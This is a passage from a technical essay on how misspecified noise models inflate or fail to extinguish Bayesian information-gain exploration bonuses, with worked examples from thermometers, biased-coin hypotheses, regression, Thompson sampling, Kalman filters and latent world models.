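If the noise is the same everywhere, estimating its variance from the data removes the inflation. Caron and colleagues suggest using the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the variance that makes the observed data most probable. When the noise is heteroskedastic, a single variance can match the average noise variance but still be wrong everywhere. Suppose an agent takes temperature readings in two rooms, each with its own fixed temperature, and the readings have a variance of 25 in the first room and 1 in the second. The agent estimates a separate mean for each room but fits one variance to all the readings. If half the data come from each room, the pooled variance is 13.

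The inflation factor is then 25/13, or 1.92, in the noisy room and 1/13, or 0.077, in the quiet one. After 100 readings in each, the formula gives an average realised gain of 0.0095 nats in the noisy room and 0.0004 in the quiet one. The gain in the noisy room is 23.5 times as large, and the ratio approaches 25 as readings accumulate. This limit is the ratio of the two true variances, because the pooled variance cancels out.

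Averaged over the rooms, the bonus is 0.0050 nats, which is correct. An overall comparison of predicted and observed scatter would also show no error. But an agent that goes where the bonus is highest will favour the noisy room, and its readings there will raise the pooled variance estimate. Once nine in ten readings come from that room, the estimate reaches 22.6. The inflation factor is then 1.1 in the noisy room and 0.04 in the quiet one, so the remaining error is mostly that the model underestimates the bonus in the quiet room.

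Fitting a variance for each room sets R to 1 in both, and after 100 readings the bonus in each room is 0.0050 nats. The agent's estimate of the noisy room's temperature is still less precise, with a standard error of 0.5 degrees compared with 0.1 in the other room. The bonuses are equal because, with a flat prior, the gain depends on the proportion by which a reading narrows the posterior. If the agent also keeps probabilities over each variance, it has two unknowns per room, and the bonuses are about twice as large but still equal. Expected gain is the same in both rooms even with the pooled variance, because it depends only on n.

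When an agent has real prior knowledge of the quantity it is measuring, correct noise variances can lead it to prefer quiet places to noisy ones. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this with an unknown function on a square, which an agent could query at 64 locations arranged in a checkerboard. The noise variance was 5 on half the tiles and almost zero on the rest. The function had a prior variance of 1, so a first reading on a noisy tile gave about 0.09 nats of information, far less than a first reading on a quiet tile.

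One predictor in the experiment had the exact noise map, and another was trained on many simulated functions with the same map. Agents rewarded for surprisal, a form of prediction error, collected data that were less useful for reconstructing the function than data from random queries. Agents trained on either of two approximations to information gain did about as well as agents trained directly on reconstruction quality. This supports using information gain as a bonus when the noise model is good, but no agent used a deliberately wrong noise map.

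### Why the damage stays in proportion

The thermometer agent recovers because the wrong variance never affects its estimate. With a flat prior, the estimate is the average of the readings, and the next reading moves it by 1/(n + 1) of the distance between them, whatever variance the agent assumes. New readings therefore have less and less influence, which makes the false gain fade. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes the same shrinking influence as a weakness of Bayesian surprise, because an agent grows "stubborn" and may overlook rare but meaningful anomalies.

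The total gain is inflated in proportion too. Between the first reading and the thousandth, an agent with R = 25 collects an average of 81 nats, compared with 3.5 under a correct model. The ratio approaches 25 as the agent takes more readings but never exceeds it. A wrong noise level in a model with one fixed unknown therefore causes only the mildest of the three failures described at the start, a bonus that is too large but fades at the normal rate. The same holds for the two rooms, each with its own constant factor.

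For the failure to get worse, the influence of new data must stop shrinking or the shocks must grow. Heavy-tailed noise can cause this. Under a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, the average of the readings never settles and the average realised gain is infinite at every n. If the noise has finite variance, it takes a more flexible model to make the failure worse. The model may contain several hypotheses that fit about equally badly, so that probability keeps moving between them, or it may allow the unknown quantity to drift, so that each new reading keeps a substantial weight. Neural networks can also make the failure worse, because their approximate updates need not shrink as data accumulates, whereas the exact updates here do.

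## Can a wrong noise model keep beliefs from settling?

A wrong noise model can keep beliefs from settling, but misjudging the variance is usually not enough to cause this. The thermometer agent settles on the right temperature because its model has a single best value for its one unknown. Beliefs can keep changing if two hypotheses fit the data equally badly, or if the agent's own choices produce evidence against whatever it currently believes. A flexible model can also fit noise with its other parameters, and may then take far longer to settle than it should.

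### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and initially finds them equally likely. Grünwald and van Ommen use this example to show how a posterior behaves when every hypothesis is wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so the log odds move up or down by ln 4 (2 bits) with equal probability. This random walk returns to its starting point infinitely often, with longer and longer excursions in between.

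Whenever the agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, it is exactly as uncertain as it was before the first flip. Its averaged prediction is then 0.5, which is correct and has an entropy of 1 bit, but under either hypothesis the outcome has an entropy of only 0.722 bits. The agent therefore expects to gain 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits from the next flip. All of this expected gain comes from randomness that neither hypothesis accounts for.

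The expected gain falls quickly as one side pulls ahead. It is 0.182 bits when heads or tails lead by one, 0.065 for a lead of two, 0.018 for three and 0.005 for four. The average total over n flips follows from how often each lead occurs:

1. Heads and tails are level about √(2n/π) times on average, counting the start. For 10,000 flips this is 79.8 times.
2. A lead of k for heads occurs about k fewer times than that, and so does a lead of k for tails.
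3. The expected gains at all possible leads add up to 0.822 bits. Multiplying by 79.8 gives 65.6 bits, and the correction from step 2 takes off 0.8.

The agent therefore expects to gain about 65 bits in total from 10,000 flips, although the question can yield at most one. It actually gains more, about 79 bits on average, because flips that move the odds back towards even produce larger gains than flips that move them away, and a fair coin moves them back more often than the agent predicts.

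After a million flips, the total expected gain is about 655 bits. The average per flip has fallen from 0.0065 to 0.00066 bits, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a plot of the average bonus would show it shrinking. But the total grows without limit, which makes this the intermediate of the three failures described at the start.

The problem is hard to see at any single moment because the agent usually looks certain. After 10,000 flips, there is about an 80% chance that it assigns one hypothesis a probability below 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion. Its expected gain exceeds 0.01 bits on only about 550 of those flips. An agent that is free to leave would probably do so while its expected gain is low, and its beliefs about the coin would then stop changing. The 65 bits accumulate only if something keeps the agent flipping, for example if the coin lies on its route to somewhere else.

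Statisticians have known since at least 1966 that a wrong model can keep beliefs from settling. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one, and gave an example in which it never converges to any distribution over that set. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, prove a result that matches the coin example. If two hypotheses fit a repeated observation equally badly, the posterior probability of each is almost certainly close to 0 or close to 1 at any late time, with equal chances of either.

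### Near ties are expensive too

An exact tie between two wrong hypotheses is rare, but a near tie also inflates the total. If the coin lands heads with probability p slightly above 1/2, the walk drifts towards the 0.8 hypothesis and eventually stays on that side. The two hypotheses are tied 1/(2p − 1) times on average, counting the start, so the same sum over leads gives a finite total.

| True probability of heads | Average total expected gain (bits) |
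|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 0.51 | 40 |
| 0.5 | no limit |

In the first row, one hypothesis is true, and the agent gains exactly the one bit available to learn. In the other rows, no hypothesis is true, and the agent takes longer to settle on the closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that after 50 flips of a coin with p = 0.6, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the evidence still does not favour 0.8.

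The agent's beliefs about the coin settle if it considers every probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because the fair coin is then among its hypotheses. But Grünwald and van Ommen found that a continuous range of parameters was not enough in regression, so a gap between hypotheses is not the only possible cause of the trouble.

### Noise-free points that spoil a regression

Their agent predicts an outcome from up to 50 input variables, using a standard linear model in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The agent learns the weights, the variance and how many inputs to include, with a prior that favours few inputs. In the control experiment, the model is correct. The true function is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, and the noise variance is 1/40.

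In the other experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. Half the points have all inputs and the outcome equal to zero, with no noise. The other half follow the same function as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40. The noise-free points lie exactly on the true function, so they look like the easiest data an agent could receive.

The model also contains a very good hypothesis, which has four inputs, the correct weights and a variance of 1/40. It has the lowest squared error of any hypothesis in the model and estimates that error correctly on average, and no other hypothesis has a smaller KL divergence from the true process. As data came in, the agent's posterior nevertheless shifted away from it to models with more and more inputs. Until about 100 data points, the agent's squared prediction error was about three times that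 of the best hypothesis. In the control experiment, the same agent did very well. These results are averages over 30 runs.

The agent did recover eventually, but it took considerably more data when it had up to 100 inputs instead of 50. In the control experiment, the extra inputs made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen say this strongly suggests that with infinitely many inputs the agent would never recover, though they could not run that experiment and have no proof. They also tried Bayesian ridge regression, in which the agent always uses all 50 inputs and a prior keeps the weights small. Its predictions were similarly poor up to a certain sample size and then improved very slowly.

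The result appears with Gaussian, uniform and polynomial inputs, and on a smaller scale if the easy points have a little scatter of their own. It disappears if the noise is the same everywhere. One prior from the literature protected the agent until the share of easy points increased. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'" and say that further work must show whether real data cause the same trouble.

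*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) provides some evidence from real data, though for a different kind of model. It fits models to real-world networks and adjusts how much weight each observation receives in Bayes' rule. Predictions were best with less than full weight on every network, which the paper attributes to the same geometric problem that affects the regression. This evidence is indirect, because a lower weight can also help when the model is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen found this in their ridge experiments when coefficients much larger than the true ones were typical under the prior.

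### How an average of wrong hypotheses can predict too well

The geometric problem is that Gaussian regression is not convex. A model is convex if any mixture of its probability distributions is also in the model. For example, all coins with a probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 form a convex model, since an even mixture of the two extremes is a fair coin. But mixing two bell curves with different centres gives a curve that is not Gaussian and may have two peaks. To make the model convex, the agent would have to allow every possible mixture of Gaussians at every input, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

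A Bayesian agent predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses weighted by the posterior. If the model is not convex, this mixture may lie outside the model and closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses whose predictions have lower log-loss. In this regression, even with the wrong model, the mixture's total expected log-loss over n data points exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most about 3 ln n nats plus a constant. At 100 data points, 3 ln n is about 14.

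Any single hypothesis in the model with nearly optimal log-loss also has nearly optimal squared error. The agent's log-loss was nearly optimal but its squared error was not, so its averaged prediction cannot have resembled any single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if there is a real chance of this happening over a range of sample sizes. It is benign if no mixture of hypotheses comes closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis.

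The regression agent's model has only one noise level, but the agent improves its log-loss by imitating two. It adopts a noise variance that is too small and leaves many weights uncertain. When all the inputs are zero, the uncertain weights are multiplied by zero, so the prediction is narrow, which fits the noise-free points. At other inputs, uncertainty about the weights widens the prediction. In their polynomial version, Grünwald and van Ommen found that after 50 data points the predicted variance at the origin was much smaller than the best single variance, while elsewhere the predicted mean was wrong. The improvement in log-loss at the origin outweighed the loss elsewhere.

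An agent that trusted its own model would have to regard this success as almost impossible. If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from it, the probability that the averaged prediction beats that hypothesis by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). Grünwald calls this the no-hypercompression inequality, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In the run that he and van Ommen plotted, the lead over the best hypothesis at about 90 data points was so large that, by this inequality, its probability is below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion.

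The fair coin also violates the inequality. If tails lead by 80 after 10,000 flips, which is not unusual, the averaged prediction has beaten the 0.8 hypothesis by 159 bits. Under the agent's own model, the probability of a margin that large is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁹.

Fixing the noise variance in advance does not necessarily help. The predicted variance can never fall below the fixed value, so hypercompression can occur only if that value is well below the best one. Further experiments confirmed this. The standard Bayesian agent performed well when the variance was fixed well above the best value. For this kind of model, underestimating the noise is much more dangerous than overestimating it.

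### From prediction error to an exploration bonus

Grünwald and van Ommen measured prediction error and how concentrated the posterior was. None of their agents received a bonus or chose its own data, so any conclusion about exploration is an inference from their results, though a fairly direct one. One of their plots shows curves for the total log-loss of the averaged prediction and of the individual hypotheses. The distance between the curves is the total mixability gap, which was introduced earlier and is closely related to realised gain. The curves separate early on, and the individual hypotheses begin to predict almost as well as their average only at about 100 data points.

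Expected gain may go wrong too, unlike with the single thermometer. For a linear model with a known noise variance, the expected gain at an input depends only on the inputs seen so far and the number of weights. After 50 data points, about 25 of them noise-free, an agent that uses four inputs would expect to gain about 0.09 nats from a typical new input. An agent that uses 50 inputs would expect about 1.6 nats, because 25 informative points leave half of its weights essentially unmeasured. Wrongly modelled noise pushes the posterior towards the larger model, so it would multiply the forward-looking bonus by about 18.

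In ridge regression the agent uses all 50 inputs from the start, so with a known variance only the realised gain can be inflated, as with the thermometer. A bonus based on expected gain can also be inflated when the agent can choose between simpler and more complex models.

### Noise as a rough function

The polynomial version has a counterpart in Gaussian processes, the distributions over functions used in the convergence rates above. A Gaussian process has a length scale, the distance over which values of the function stay similar. With a short length scale, the function varies so quickly that neighbouring readings can look unrelated, as very noisy readings do.

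Suppose an agent measures a constant quantity at scattered points in a cube with sides of length 1. The readings have a noise variance of 25, but the agent fixes the noise variance at 1. If it assumes a smooth function, the scatter is far too large for the noise model, which raises log-loss by about 10.4 nats per reading. If it assumes a function with a variance of 24 and a length scale shorter than the distance between readings, the readings should look independent, with a variance of 24 + 1 = 25, which matches the data. An agent that fits the length scale to its data will therefore strongly prefer the rough function.

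The rough function gives the model many more separate regions to learn about in the same box. With a length scale of 0.5, the box contains about 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions, and a reading in one gives little information about the others. With a length scale of 0.05, it contains about 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. If the variances are the same as before, the first reading in each region has an expected gain of ½ ln 25, or 1.61 nats. The total expected gain from these first readings is then about 13 nats for the longer length scale and about 12,900 nats for the shorter one.

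This bonus still runs out after the agent has covered all 8,000 regions. But if the fitted length scale keeps shrinking as readings fill the box, each new reading seems to fall in a new region, and the expected gain stays near 1.61 nats. That would be the worst of the three failures because the bonus would always stay above a positive minimum.

Repeated readings at exactly the same point would expose the error, because a function has only one value there, so any scatter must be noise. A prior that rules out very short length scales would also limit the damage. Letting the agent learn the noise variance helps less than one might expect, because a rough function and a large noise variance fit the data equally well until some readings are closer together than the length scale.

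These figures only illustrate how the confusion would work. The closest experiment is the polynomial version of the regression, where the true function was zero everywhere. After 100 data points, about half of them noise-free points at the origin, the agent's estimate still differed from zero over much of the range.

### When the agent chooses its own data

In the examples so far, the agent's beliefs do not affect the data it receives. An exploring agent chooses what to observe, and its choices can keep its beliefs from settling even without a tie. Economists have studied this using the example of firms that set prices while learning about demand. In an early example by Nyarko (1991), a seller with a wrong demand model switches between a high and a low price forever, because each price produces evidence in favour of the other.

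*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) adds a third price and shows that the outcome depends on the seller's patience. The seller considers two states of demand and can set a price of −1, 0 or 1 on a normalised scale. In state 1 she expects an average profit of 1 from the price 1 and −3 from the price −1, and in state 0 these profits are swapped. The price 0 has an expected profit of 0 in both states, so she learns nothing from it.

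Both outer prices actually yield an average profit of −1.3, and the middle price yields −0.3. When the seller is nearly sure of state 1, she charges 1. The average profit of −1.3 is closer to the −3 she would expect in state 0 (1.7 away) than to the 1 she would expect in state 1 (2.3 away), so the evidence moves her towards state 0. At the price −1, the evidence moves her towards state 1 for the same reason, so her beliefs are always pushed back to the middle.

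An impatient seller eventually reaches beliefs at which the middle price looks best. She then charges it forever, and her beliefs stop changing. A patient seller calculates, near even odds, that learning the true state is worth a great deal, so she keeps experimenting with the outer prices, and neither her prices nor her beliefs ever converge. There is no answer for her to find, and she earns −1.3 per unit of time instead of −0.3.

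The seller keeps experimenting only if her discount rate is below 6/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in her profits. Doubling σ cuts this critical rate to a quarter, so a seller with noisier profits must be more patient to keep experimenting.

The seller knows the noise level but is wrong about expected profits, so this is not an example of a wrong noise model. The example is still relevant because patience makes information valuable, as an exploration bonus does. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the value of more information fades as data accumulate if the agent's model is correct, but an agent with a misspecified model can keep seeing value in more information indefinitely. They do not study bonuses, but a large enough bonus for information could plausibly keep an impatient seller experimenting too.

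Dai and colleagues analyse Thompson sampling, a common exploration method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. With two actions and two hypotheses that recommend different actions, they find three main outcomes. If each action produces evidence for the hypothesis that recommends it, beliefs settle on one of the two, and which one depends on early luck. If one hypothesis fits better under both actions, beliefs settle on that one. If each action produces evidence against the hypothesis that recommends it, beliefs fluctuate forever and the agent keeps using both actions.

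A pair of slot machines shows how the last outcome would affect information gain. Suppose the agent is convinced that one machine pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but does not know which is which. Both actually pay out with probability 0.4. The agent sees more failures than successes on whichever machine it favours, so it shifts its belief towards the other. Its log odds move in steps of 2 bits, as with the coin, but now they tend to drift back towards even odds.

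Averaged over how often each level of belief occurs in the long run, the expected gain is 0.103 bits per pull. This average doesn't fall with further data, although individual gains still dip close to zero. Over 10,000 pulls the total is about 1,030 bits, compared with 65 for the fair coin, and again there was only one bit to learn. If both machines pay out with probability 0.5, the agent's belief no longer tends to return towards uncertainty and instead follows a random walk, as it did with the coin. With 0.6, each machine produces evidence for the hypothesis that favours it, and the agent becomes certain of one of the two wrong hypotheses.

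It is less clear whether such cycles are common. Dai and colleagues find that, under mild symmetry assumptions, keeping all the hypotheses under consideration becomes harder as their number grows. They expect large sets to shrink to one hypothesis or to a few that keep alternating. They also note that when a seller misjudges how strongly demand responds to price, the seller's beliefs can cycle forever with two hypotheses and Thompson sampling. In earlier work that used a continuous range of hypotheses and a different decision rule, the seller's beliefs settle.

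### When beliefs do settle

For data that arrive independently from a fixed process, the main result showing that beliefs settle is a theorem in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006). Under two main conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to this best one, and the model must not be too complex. Misspecification makes the second condition harder to check, because the measure of complexity must account for mixtures of hypotheses. If the model is convex, that measure reduces to a more familiar one, and there can be only one best hypothesis.

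Kleijn and van der Vaart show, as a consequence of the theorem, that an agent that assumes Gaussian noise can still learn the right regression function when the noise is not Gaussian. An incorrect noise shape alone therefore does not keep beliefs from settling. The regression with noise-free points does not contradict this, because its noise depends on the input, and Grünwald and van Ommen show in a later version of their paper that the standard theorems do not cover their model.

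Beliefs may still fail to settle when several hypotheses are equally good. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of an agent that considers only means of at most −1 or at least 1 when the true mean is 0, so −1 and 1 are equally close to the truth. An extended version of the theorem shows that the posterior concentrates near the pair, but does not guarantee that the agent ever settles on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart call this case somewhat artificial and know of no more interesting example in the complex models that concern them most.

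Beliefs need stricter conditions to settle when the model is wrong than when it is correct. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which putting prior probability near the best hypothesis is not enough. Convexity is not always necessary. Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, observe that models with a fixed set of parameters are seldom convex. They prove that beliefs settle without convexity if the parameters lie in a closed, bounded range, the fit changes continuously with them, and a single best setting stands out clearly from the rest. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that beliefs settle under mild assumptions for exponential models, a broad family that includes the Gaussian and the coin-flip model.

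According to a review by Jewson (2026), *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the posterior of a sufficiently regular but misspecified model still approaches a Gaussian centred on the best parameter setting, but its spread doesn't match the real uncertainty of the estimate. As with the thermometer, a bonus based on realised gain may have the wrong size, but it still fades at the normal rate.

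## What happens when a model treats noise as a hidden state or a drifting quantity?

When a model treats noise as a hidden state or a drifting quantity, information gain never runs out, and the agent doesn't expect it to. The entropy of the prior caps the total gain about a fixed unknown. But if the model introduces a new unknown at every step, each one adds its entropy to the cap, so the cap rises as long as the agent keeps observing. A large total gain then no longer counts as evidence against the model, because the model predicted it.

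### A thermometer that the agent expects to drift

Suppose the true temperature is fixed and the readings scatter around it with a variance of 1. The agent knows the noise variance but wrongly assumes that the temperature takes a small random step between readings. The exact Bayesian method for such a model is the Kalman filter. It keeps a Gaussian belief about the current temperature and moves its estimate by a fraction K of the distance to each new reading. Write r for the noise variance, q for the assumed variance of each step, and P for the variance of the belief just before a reading. After many readings K and P settle at constant values, which follow from four steps:

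1. The weight of a new reading is K = P/(P + r), so P = K r/(1 − K).
2. The reading reduces the variance of the belief from P to (1 − K)P.
3. The assumed drift then adds q. For the variance to return to P, q must equal KP, which is K² r/(1 − K).
4. The expected gain about the current temperature is half the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new variances.

Hence:

expected gain = −½ ln(1 − K)

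With r = 1 and an assumed drift variance of 0.011, K is 0.1 and the agent expects 0.053 nats from every reading, however many it takes. This is a true bonus floor, the worst of the three failures described at the start. An agent that assumed a fixed temperature, with a flat prior, would expect the same gain from its tenth reading and less from each later one.

| Assumed drift per reading (standard deviation, degrees) | K | Bonus floor (nats per reading) | Readings after which a fixed-temperature model expects the same gain |
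|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |

For small drifts, the floor is roughly half the ratio of the drift's standard deviation to the noise's, so making the drift ten times smaller makes the floor only ten times lower. In the last row, the modeled temperature drifts by only about 0.1 degrees over 10,000 readings, but by then the agent's bonus is ten times what a fixed-temperature model would give.

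For K = 0.1, realised gain averages 0.050 nats per reading, only 5% below the expected gain, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. Over 10,000 readings the agent expects to collect about 530 nats, compared with 6.9 nats for a model that assumes a fixed temperature and starts from the same prior standard deviation of 10 degrees. The agent's estimate does not improve to match. Because it always gives the newest reading the same weight, its standard error stays at 0.23 degrees, which an ordinary average reaches after 19 readings. Constant step sizes in neural-network training can have a similar effect.

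### How underestimated noise turns into drift

An agent may also arrive at a drift model by fitting one. Suppose the readings have a variance of 25, the agent fixes the noise variance at 1, and it chooses the drift variance that makes its data most probable. With a fixed temperature and an inflation factor of R, its average log-loss per reading in the long run is, up to a constant,

½ [ −ln(1 − K) + 2R(1 − K)/(2 − K) ]

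This is lowest where (2 − K)² = 2R(1 − K). For R = 25, K is 0.98, which corresponds to a drift variance of 46. At each reading, the agent almost entirely discards its old estimate and expects to gain 1.94 nats. If it had assumed a fixed temperature, the same error in the noise level would have inflated only its realised gain, and that gain would have faded.

The fitted model also appears sound, because it predicts a forecast-error variance of 48 and the actual variance is 49. A mildly wrong model is safer, since the best-fitting drift is zero when R is 2 or less. If the agent can also fit the noise variance, the model can represent the correct explanation, and the fitted drift again goes to zero with enough data.

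### A fair die worth ln 6 nats per throw

A hidden state can keep information gain above zero even without drift. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) considers a world model that represents the current state of the world by a variable z. To favour useful exploration over random events, Belikov suggests measuring information gain as the KL divergence from the model's prediction of z to its belief about z after the new observation.

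A fair die is a counterexample to this, as Belikov points out. If z is the face that comes up, the model gives each face a probability of 1/6 before the throw, so the entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. After the throw, the agent knows the face and the entropy is zero, so it gains 1.79 nats every time. Subtracting aleatoric uncertainty, as is usual, removes nothing because the observation is certain given z, and all of the die's randomness therefore counts as epistemic. If the model had treated the face as noise with known probabilities, the gain would have been zero.

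Both models predict the throws equally well. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives a continuous example, in which an action's random reward can be described in two ways. In the first, the reward is a hidden mean, redrawn at each step from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. In the second, it is a fixed mean of 0.5 plus noise of variance 2. The rewards have the same distribution under both descriptions, so an agent can't tell which is correct, however much data it has. But an agent that wants to learn the current hidden mean expects to gain ½ ln 2, or 0.347, nats of information from every reward, while an agent that already knows the fixed mean expects to gain none.

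Neither description is misspecified, so even a perfect check of the model's predictions would not find the floor. The floor depends on how the model divides the scatter between a hidden state and noise. Liu and colleagues argue that this choice should not affect whether an environment counts as changing. Several algorithms for changing environments tend to explore too much, and Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the algorithms' reliance on hidden variables.

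### Gain about states and gain about parameters

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, separates information gain about hidden states from information gain about the model's parameters. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls the first "salience" and the second "novelty". *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) divides novelty into two parts, one for the parameters that link states to observations and one for the probabilities of moving between states. Salience and novelty are both forms of expected Bayesian surprise, so a reader can't tell from that name alone which one an agent is seeking.

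*Scaling active inference* (2019) writes them as two entropy differences:

state gain = H[ predicted observation ] − average of H[ observation, given the state ]

parameter gain = H[ predicted state ] − average of H[ state, given the parameters ]

Suppose an agent sees each throw of a fair die but starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the six faces. Its state gain is 1.79 nats on the first throw and, on average, almost the same on every later one. Its parameter gain is 0.34 nats on the first throw and about 0.0025 after 1,000 throws, when the agent knows the die's probabilities well. State gain is then about 700 times as large as parameter gain.

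When the agent observes the state directly, the second term of the state gain is zero, so the gain equals the entropy of the agent's prediction. Rewarding the state gain would then recreate the entropy-seeking agent that watches a detuned television. In its experiments, which use fully observed environments, *Scaling active inference* omits the state gain and keeps the parameter gain.

### What Latent Bayesian Surprise rewards

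Many world models contain a latent state, a compressed internal description of what is happening, and they provide a cheap measure of state gain. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, built a bonus on it. Their model has three parts:

- The latent prior predicts the next latent state from the current state and the action.
- The latent posterior infers the same latent state after the agent has also seen the next state.
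- The reconstruction model predicts the next state from the latent state.

The bonus is the KL divergence from the latent prior to the latent posterior. Unlike the bonus in *VIME*, it doesn't require updating the network's weights. Dreamer-family world models already contain a latent prior and posterior, so Mazzaglia and colleagues could add their bonus to such a model without training extra networks.

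They expect the bonus for noise to be small because noise "carr[ies] no novel information" for the agent's beliefs. That is a good argument about parameters, but their bonus measures information gain about a latent state that is new at every step. They also want this state to hold everything needed to generate the next observation. For a die, that includes the face it lands on, so the agent would get a bonus for every throw if the model achieved this.

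For learnable transitions the bonus fades as the latent prior improves. For noise, the outcome depends on how training weighs two costs. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and subtracts β times the same KL divergence that serves as the bonus, so the model pays a price for recording anything unpredictable. The trade-off has a simple solution if the noise is Gaussian with variance V and the reconstruction model assumes a fixed variance r, as it does when training uses squared error:

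1. An error of variance D in the reconstruction costs D/(2r) nats.
2. Recording the outcome accurately enough to leave only that error takes a KL divergence of ½ ln(V/D) on average, at a price of β per nat.
3. The total cost is lowest at D = βr. If V is smaller than that, the cheapest choice is to record nothing.

The inflation factor R is V/r here, so after training

average bonus for pure noise = ½ ln(R/β) if R is greater than β, and otherwise zero

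| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct noise level, R = 1 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise underestimated, R = 25 | 3.91 | 2.76 | 1.61 | 1.26 |

At β = 1, the standard setting for a model of this kind, underestimating the noise leaves a floor, but using the correct noise level does not. Below 1, even the correct noise level leaves a floor. Mazzaglia and colleagues used β = 0.01 for video games, 0.1 for ordinary control tasks and 2 for tasks with deliberate randomness. In a version of the Mountain Car control task with a small noisy TV, their agent covered 82% to 87% of the possible states, compared with 92% without the TV. This is good evidence for the method at β = 2. The formula suggests that the same agent at β = 0.1 would have kept getting reward from the TV, although real networks and non-Gaussian noise may behave differently. With a high β, the model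 may stop recording small surprises that it could have learned from.

Using a latent state doesn't require this choice. Plan2Explore, another exploration method for world models, rewards disagreement among the members of an ensemble about the next latent state. This disagreement stands in for information gain about the parameters, so the reward for noise should fade if the members converge.

### What is knowing the face good for?

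A defender of state gain can object that the agent does learn something from the throw, namely which face came up. The calculation of 1.79 nats is correct, and for some purposes state gain is what an agent needs. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is in a building should look for landmarks, even if it knows the map perfectly.

The robot's position helps it predict what it will see next, but the last throw of a die of known bias doesn't help predict the next throw. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) makes this difference precise for agents that choose between actions with random rewards. It defines incremental predictive information as the mutual information between the current reward and all future rewards, given the past rewards. This quantity depends only on the distribution of the rewards, so it is the same under any two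 models that predict the same rewards. It is zero for the die and for the hidden mean that is redrawn at every step, under either description.

Their example with two coins shows how large the gap can be. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, but at each step there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin that is equally likely to be either type. One toss reveals the second coin's type, a state gain of almost one bit, but only about 0.00007 bits of that helps predict the next toss. An agent paid a dollar for each head should always toss the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents per toss. An agent using Thompson sampling keeps returning to the second coin and averages at most 75 cents per toss.

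Agents that explicitly seek information make the same mistake if they seek it about the present. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose success probabilities are redrawn each round. The probabilities for the first and second actions are equally likely to be 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. The first action succeeds more often on average, at 35%. An agent that values information about which action is best in the current round keeps trying the second one, and its success rate falls to 32.9%. An agent that values only information about future rounds always takes the first action.

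This reply works for the die but not for the drifting thermometer. An agent with K = 0.1 calculates that each reading carries 0.026 nats of information about future readings, roughly half of the expected gain, because it believes its old knowledge is becoming outdated. Restricting the bonus to predictive information would therefore only halve the floor. The error is in the assumed drift, which only a better model can correct.

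### When the bonus should not fade

If the temperature does drift with a variance of 0.011 per reading, the same filter is correct and the 0.053 nats are real information gain. The agent that assumes a fixed temperature now does worse, because its average lags behind the true temperature. After 1,000 readings its typical error is 1.9 degrees, compared with 0.32 for the filter. It also expects to learn almost nothing from another reading, so it would probably stop taking readings.

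In most of the changing environments that Liu and colleagues care about, total predictive information grows in proportion to time, so a bonus that never fades is appropriate there.

A changing world can even justify exploring an action that is never worth taking for its reward alone. Song and colleagues test this in a task with six actions and 100 rounds, where the rewards change after round 50. In the first half, the sixth action is never the best, but its average reward reveals which action will be best in the second half. Their agent gave up some early reward to try the sixth action, then found the new best action almost immediately after the change. Agents that sought information only about the current best action had no reason to try the sixth.

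## Why do Bayesian neural networks mislabel noise as ignorance?

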